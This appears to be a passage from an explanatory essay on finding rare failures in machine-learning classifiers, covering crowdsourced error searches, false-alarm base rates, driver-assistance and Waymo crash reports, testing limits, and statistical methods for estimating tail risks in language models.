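The researchers needed several attempts to make this work. At first, workers had to wait up to a few hours to learn whether they had succeeded. When the researchers showed them the classifier's answer immediately, many looked for harmless pages that it had labelled as hate speech, because those were easier to find than hate speech it had missed, which was the more serious error. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The researchers then split the task in two to ask for missed hate speech separately.

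The researchers also checked pages sampled evenly across the classifiers' range of confidence. They found errors in 16% of these pages for the adult-content classifier and 9% for the hate-speech classifier, compared with just over 25% and 27% of the workers' submissions. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier was 100% confident that the page was harmless. A new model trained on some of the workers' pages could classify others correctly, which shows that many of the errors they found followed a pattern. The new model did badly on the errors found by sampling, so the two methods were finding different kinds of error.

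Workers saw the classifier's answer before deciding whether to submit a page, so the 27% doesn't measure how well people predict errors. Workers could also earn a small bonus for pages that the classifier had labelled correctly with low confidence, which may explain some of the submissions that weren't errors. Attenberg and colleagues don't report how many pages people tried and dropped, or what share of all the classifiers' errors they found. The experiment shows that people with quick feedback and a reason to search can find confident errors that routine checks miss, but not that they could have predicted those errors.

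In 2021, Google set a similar challenge with photographs, inviting people to search the Open Images collection for pictures that models confidently misclassify, using 24 target labels (Android Police, *Machine learning faces its toughest challenge yet*, 2021). One difficult example was a racing car seen from an unusual angle through the shimmer of a hot track. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* gives people more guidance. Software approximates the model's confident predictions with simple rules, and workers work on one rule at a time.

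### Rare failures and false alarms

Someone who is good at spotting failures can still be wrong nearly every time they warn of one. Take a reviewer who flags 75% of the images that a model will get wrong and 25% of those it will get right. On the earlier estimate, people would do about this well if they judged Meding and colleagues' trivial and impossible photographs one at a time, so it is a generous assumption for ordinary images. If the model fails on a share *f* of images, the share of flags that are right is

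0.75*f* / (0.75*f* + 0.25(1 − *f*))

Here are the results for 100,000 images at two failure rates:

| Failure rate | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Flags that are right | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22,500 | 17,500 | 56% | 7,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 75 | 24,975 | 0.3% | 25 |

The reviewer misses a quarter of the failures in both cases. At the lower failure rate, though, successes are so common that wrongly flagging a quarter of them produces far more false warnings than correct ones. For half of the flags to be right, the reviewer would have to flag only about one success in 1,330 and still catch 75% of the failures. Software that flags inputs using the classifier's own confidence has the same problem. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would flag roughly 77% of failures and 23% of successes under the bell-curve model used earlier, and only about 0.3% of its flags would be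 right.

Real reviewers may also miss more than a quarter of failures when failures are rare. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites two laboratory studies in which people looked for hazards in road scenes. When half of the scenes contained a hazard, people detected hazards with 80% accuracy from clips lasting less than half a second. When only 1% of the scenes contained one, people who saw brief clips missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. Looking for hazards is different from predicting a machine's errors, but reviewers who rarely see a failure may become less alert in the same way.

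The best reply is that a warning can be worth checking even if it is probably false. If the classifier fails on one input in 1,000, about one flag in 334 is right. If it costs $1 to check a flag and $10,000 to deal with a failure, the operator spends about $334 on checks for each $10,000 loss prevented. People can also identify which failures would be expensive, which a classifier's confidence doesn't measure. But checking flags doesn't prevent the 25 failures in the table that the reviewer didn't flag, each of which also costs $10,000.

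A rare object can also cause several failures in a short time, because many vehicles run the same software. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes a pickup truck that was being towed backwards through Phoenix, at an angle to the tow truck and partly in the next lane. One of Waymo's driverless taxis hit the pickup, and a second hit it several minutes later. Nobody was hurt. Waymo calls this configuration "exceptionally rare", but the risk to the second taxi was much higher than that suggests, because the pickup was still on the road.

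### After the model changes

A judgement about one model sometimes applies to others. The poses that fooled Inception-v3 mostly fooled other networks of that period too, so a list of difficult poses would have been useful for several of them. But someone who still expected Gemini 1.5 Flash to fail on most turned objects would have been wrong nearly every time in Ollikka and colleagues' test.

Acting on a reviewer's advice can also make that advice less useful later. Suppose a model has 100 known failures, the reviewer flags 75 of them, and developers fix 70 of those without causing new ones. The reviewer flags only five of the 30 failures left, so their success rate falls from 75% to 17%. Their judgement hasn't changed, but most of the remaining failures are ones they couldn't foresee.

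Developers can avoid this problem by keeping the images and discarding the predictions. A collection of images of overturned vehicles is still a useful test after an update, regardless of how people expected the old version to perform. Developers have to run every new version on the whole collection, including the images that the previous version classified correctly, because an update can also introduce errors.

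### Road crashes and known limits

An overturned lorry is the obvious example of a road hazard in an unusual pose. On 1 June 2020, a Tesla crashed through the roof of one on a motorway in Taiwan. According to Taiwan English News' *Tesla on autopilot crashes into overturned truck* (2020), the driver told police that the car was on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, at about 110 km/h, and that he braked as soon as he saw the lorry. This preliminary police account doesn't establish what the car's cameras detected, so the crash isn't good evidence that a classifier misread the lorry.

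The same caution applies to a crash in Culver City, California, that the NTSB investigated. A Tesla with Autopilot ran into a fire engine parked diagonally across its lane, after the car in front moved over to avoid it. The fire engine's position was unusual, but that alone doesn't show that the software failed to recognise it. For the towed pickup, Waymo reports an incorrect prediction of how the pickup would move, not a failure to see it.

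In March 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a car that had stopped in its lane in Philadelphia, killing two people. It was night, and the Ford was traveling at about 72 mph. The NTSB found that the Ford's camera system had not detected a threat. A second system, which combines camera and radar data, detected the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, probably from the radar signal, but the system's confidence that the car was a threat was too low to trigger emergency braking.

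The stopped car was upright and the Ford approached it from behind, as drivers usually see other cars. But it was standing still in a motorway lane, which is unusual, so the case is closer to a context shift than to an unusual pose. The finding also leaves open whether the camera system failed to recognise the car or recognised it without treating it as a danger. The NTSB gives the probable cause as the driver's failure to respond, due to alcohol and probably phone use. For a similar crash in San Antonio a week earlier, the NTSB lists the system's inability to "detect and respond to the stationary vehicle ahead" as a contributing cause.

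The failure in these cases was foreseeable. Ford has stated that it doesn't expect current camera and radar systems to detect a stationary vehicle as a hazard at night and at highway speed. The owner's manual warned that automatic braking could work less well at night, although it also described the system as operating up to the car's maximum speed. Yet the car allowed hands-free driving under those conditions and relied on the driver to step in. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the road for about one second in total. The NTSB's recommendations included federal guidelines for such systems, with speed limits based on what the systems can do.

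Companies can act quickly when they decide to. Waymo began updating its software nine days after the collisions with the towed pickup. But a fix for one form of a failure may not cover the next. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six occasions in April 2026 when Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into motorway construction zones. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had put measures in place. On 18 May, seven of its cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo says the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The company restricted motorway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update.

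Anyone listing motorway hazards would include construction zones, so this is a better example of a foreseeable recognition failure than the rarer cases. Recognising a hazard isn't always enough to avoid it, either. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that would detect a flooded lane on a fast road and slow down, but might not stop.

### Testing, approval and supervision

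How accurate people's warnings need to be depends on how the operator uses them. The reviewer who flags 75% of failures and 25% of successes would be useful for *choosing what to test*. If the model fails on one image in 1,000, then 1,000 random images contain one failure on average, while 1,000 flagged images contain three. Testing the other 997 takes only some computing time and labelling. Failures the reviewer misses are no harder to find than before, as long as the developer also tests some images at random.

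Approving a system for use requires knowing how many failures remain. If developers fixed everything the reviewer flagged, the failure rate would fall by three quarters, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 4,000. But the reviewer can't know either figure, and the same advice might have reduced a rate of 1 in 10 to 1 in 40. An approver who counts it as evidence of safety that nobody can think of another way for the system to fail is assuming the reviewer missed almost nothing.

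Random tests can put a limit on the failure rate. If *n* tests on typical images produce no failures, the true rate is below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. But the tests have to match the conditions of use. The Mach-E did well in official tests with a stopped car, but the US programme tested automatic braking at no more than 25 mph, and the European programme at no more than about 50 mph. Both fatal crashes happened above 70 mph. From September 2029, a US standard will require automatic braking in most new cars to prevent a collision with a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and about 90 mph, the braking only has to activate.

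*Watching a system at work* leaves even less room for error. If the same reviewer saw one image a second, they would raise a false alarm about every four seconds, give a correct warning about every 22 minutes, and miss a failure about every 67 minutes. Few people would keep reacting to alarms that are almost always false. The warning must also come early enough to be useful. In Philadelphia, even a fully attentive driver going 71 mph would have had the stopped car in view for about five seconds at most, and less if the car ahead blocked the view.

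Plaut argues that constant human supervision becomes impractical as the number of AI systems grows, and that people may react too slowly. He proposes that a system should detect when it is uncertain or in an unfamiliar situation, ask for help, and act cautiously until help arrives. His group tested this in a simple video game where, during training, a coin was always at the right-hand end of each level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. Asking for help whenever the agent's highest action probability was low improved its results somewhat, though this rule would miss any confident error. Several more sophisticated detectors did no better than asking at random.

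### Failures too rare to find by trying inputs

Some failures may be so rare that neither people nor search programs find an example, yet common enough to matter in a system that handles billions of inputs. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that developers then need to estimate the probability of a failure without relying on finding one. It is mainly about catastrophic behaviour by advanced AI systems, but classifiers pose the same statistical problem. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about 3 million random tests without a failure.

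*Importance sampling* reduces the number of tests needed by deliberately making failures more common and then correcting the estimate to account for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this by altering a language model so that it gives harmful answers more often. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered one does so once in 10. In 500 tries, the altered model would give about 50 harmful answers. If each of those is 1,000 times less likely from the original model, it counts as 1/1,000 of a harmful answer, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. The original model would have a 5% chance of giving any harmful answers in 500 tries.

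Another method splits a rare event into a series of more common steps. A program scores how close each input comes to causing the failure, keeps the top tenth, generates similar inputs that score at least as high, and repeats. If six steps lead to the failure, its estimated probability is (1/10)<sup>6</sup>, or one in a million. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses this method to estimate probabilities between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It also proposes a way of scoring estimates that can penalise underestimates more than overestimates, since missing a real danger may be worse than raising a false alarm.

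The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate such probabilities from the network's internal workings. In its example, a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once. If each is active 1% of the time and they are independent, the probability is (1/100)<sup>20</sup>, or 10<sup>−40</sup>. But if they are always active together, the probability is 1 in 100. The center reports that its methods had not yet done better than importance sampling in experiments.

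An estimate of an event nobody has observed is hard to check. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) found that its estimates agreed closely with direct sampling wherever both were used, but it makes no claim about accuracy for much smaller probabilities. All the experiments in these 2026 papers used language models, so it is unknown how well the methods would work for classifiers and unusual poses.

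Each estimate also applies only to a stated mix of inputs. For a road camera, someone would have to specify how often vehicles overturn, get towed backwards or stop in a motorway lane. If they forget overturned vehicles, the estimated failure rate won't account for them, however good the statistics are.
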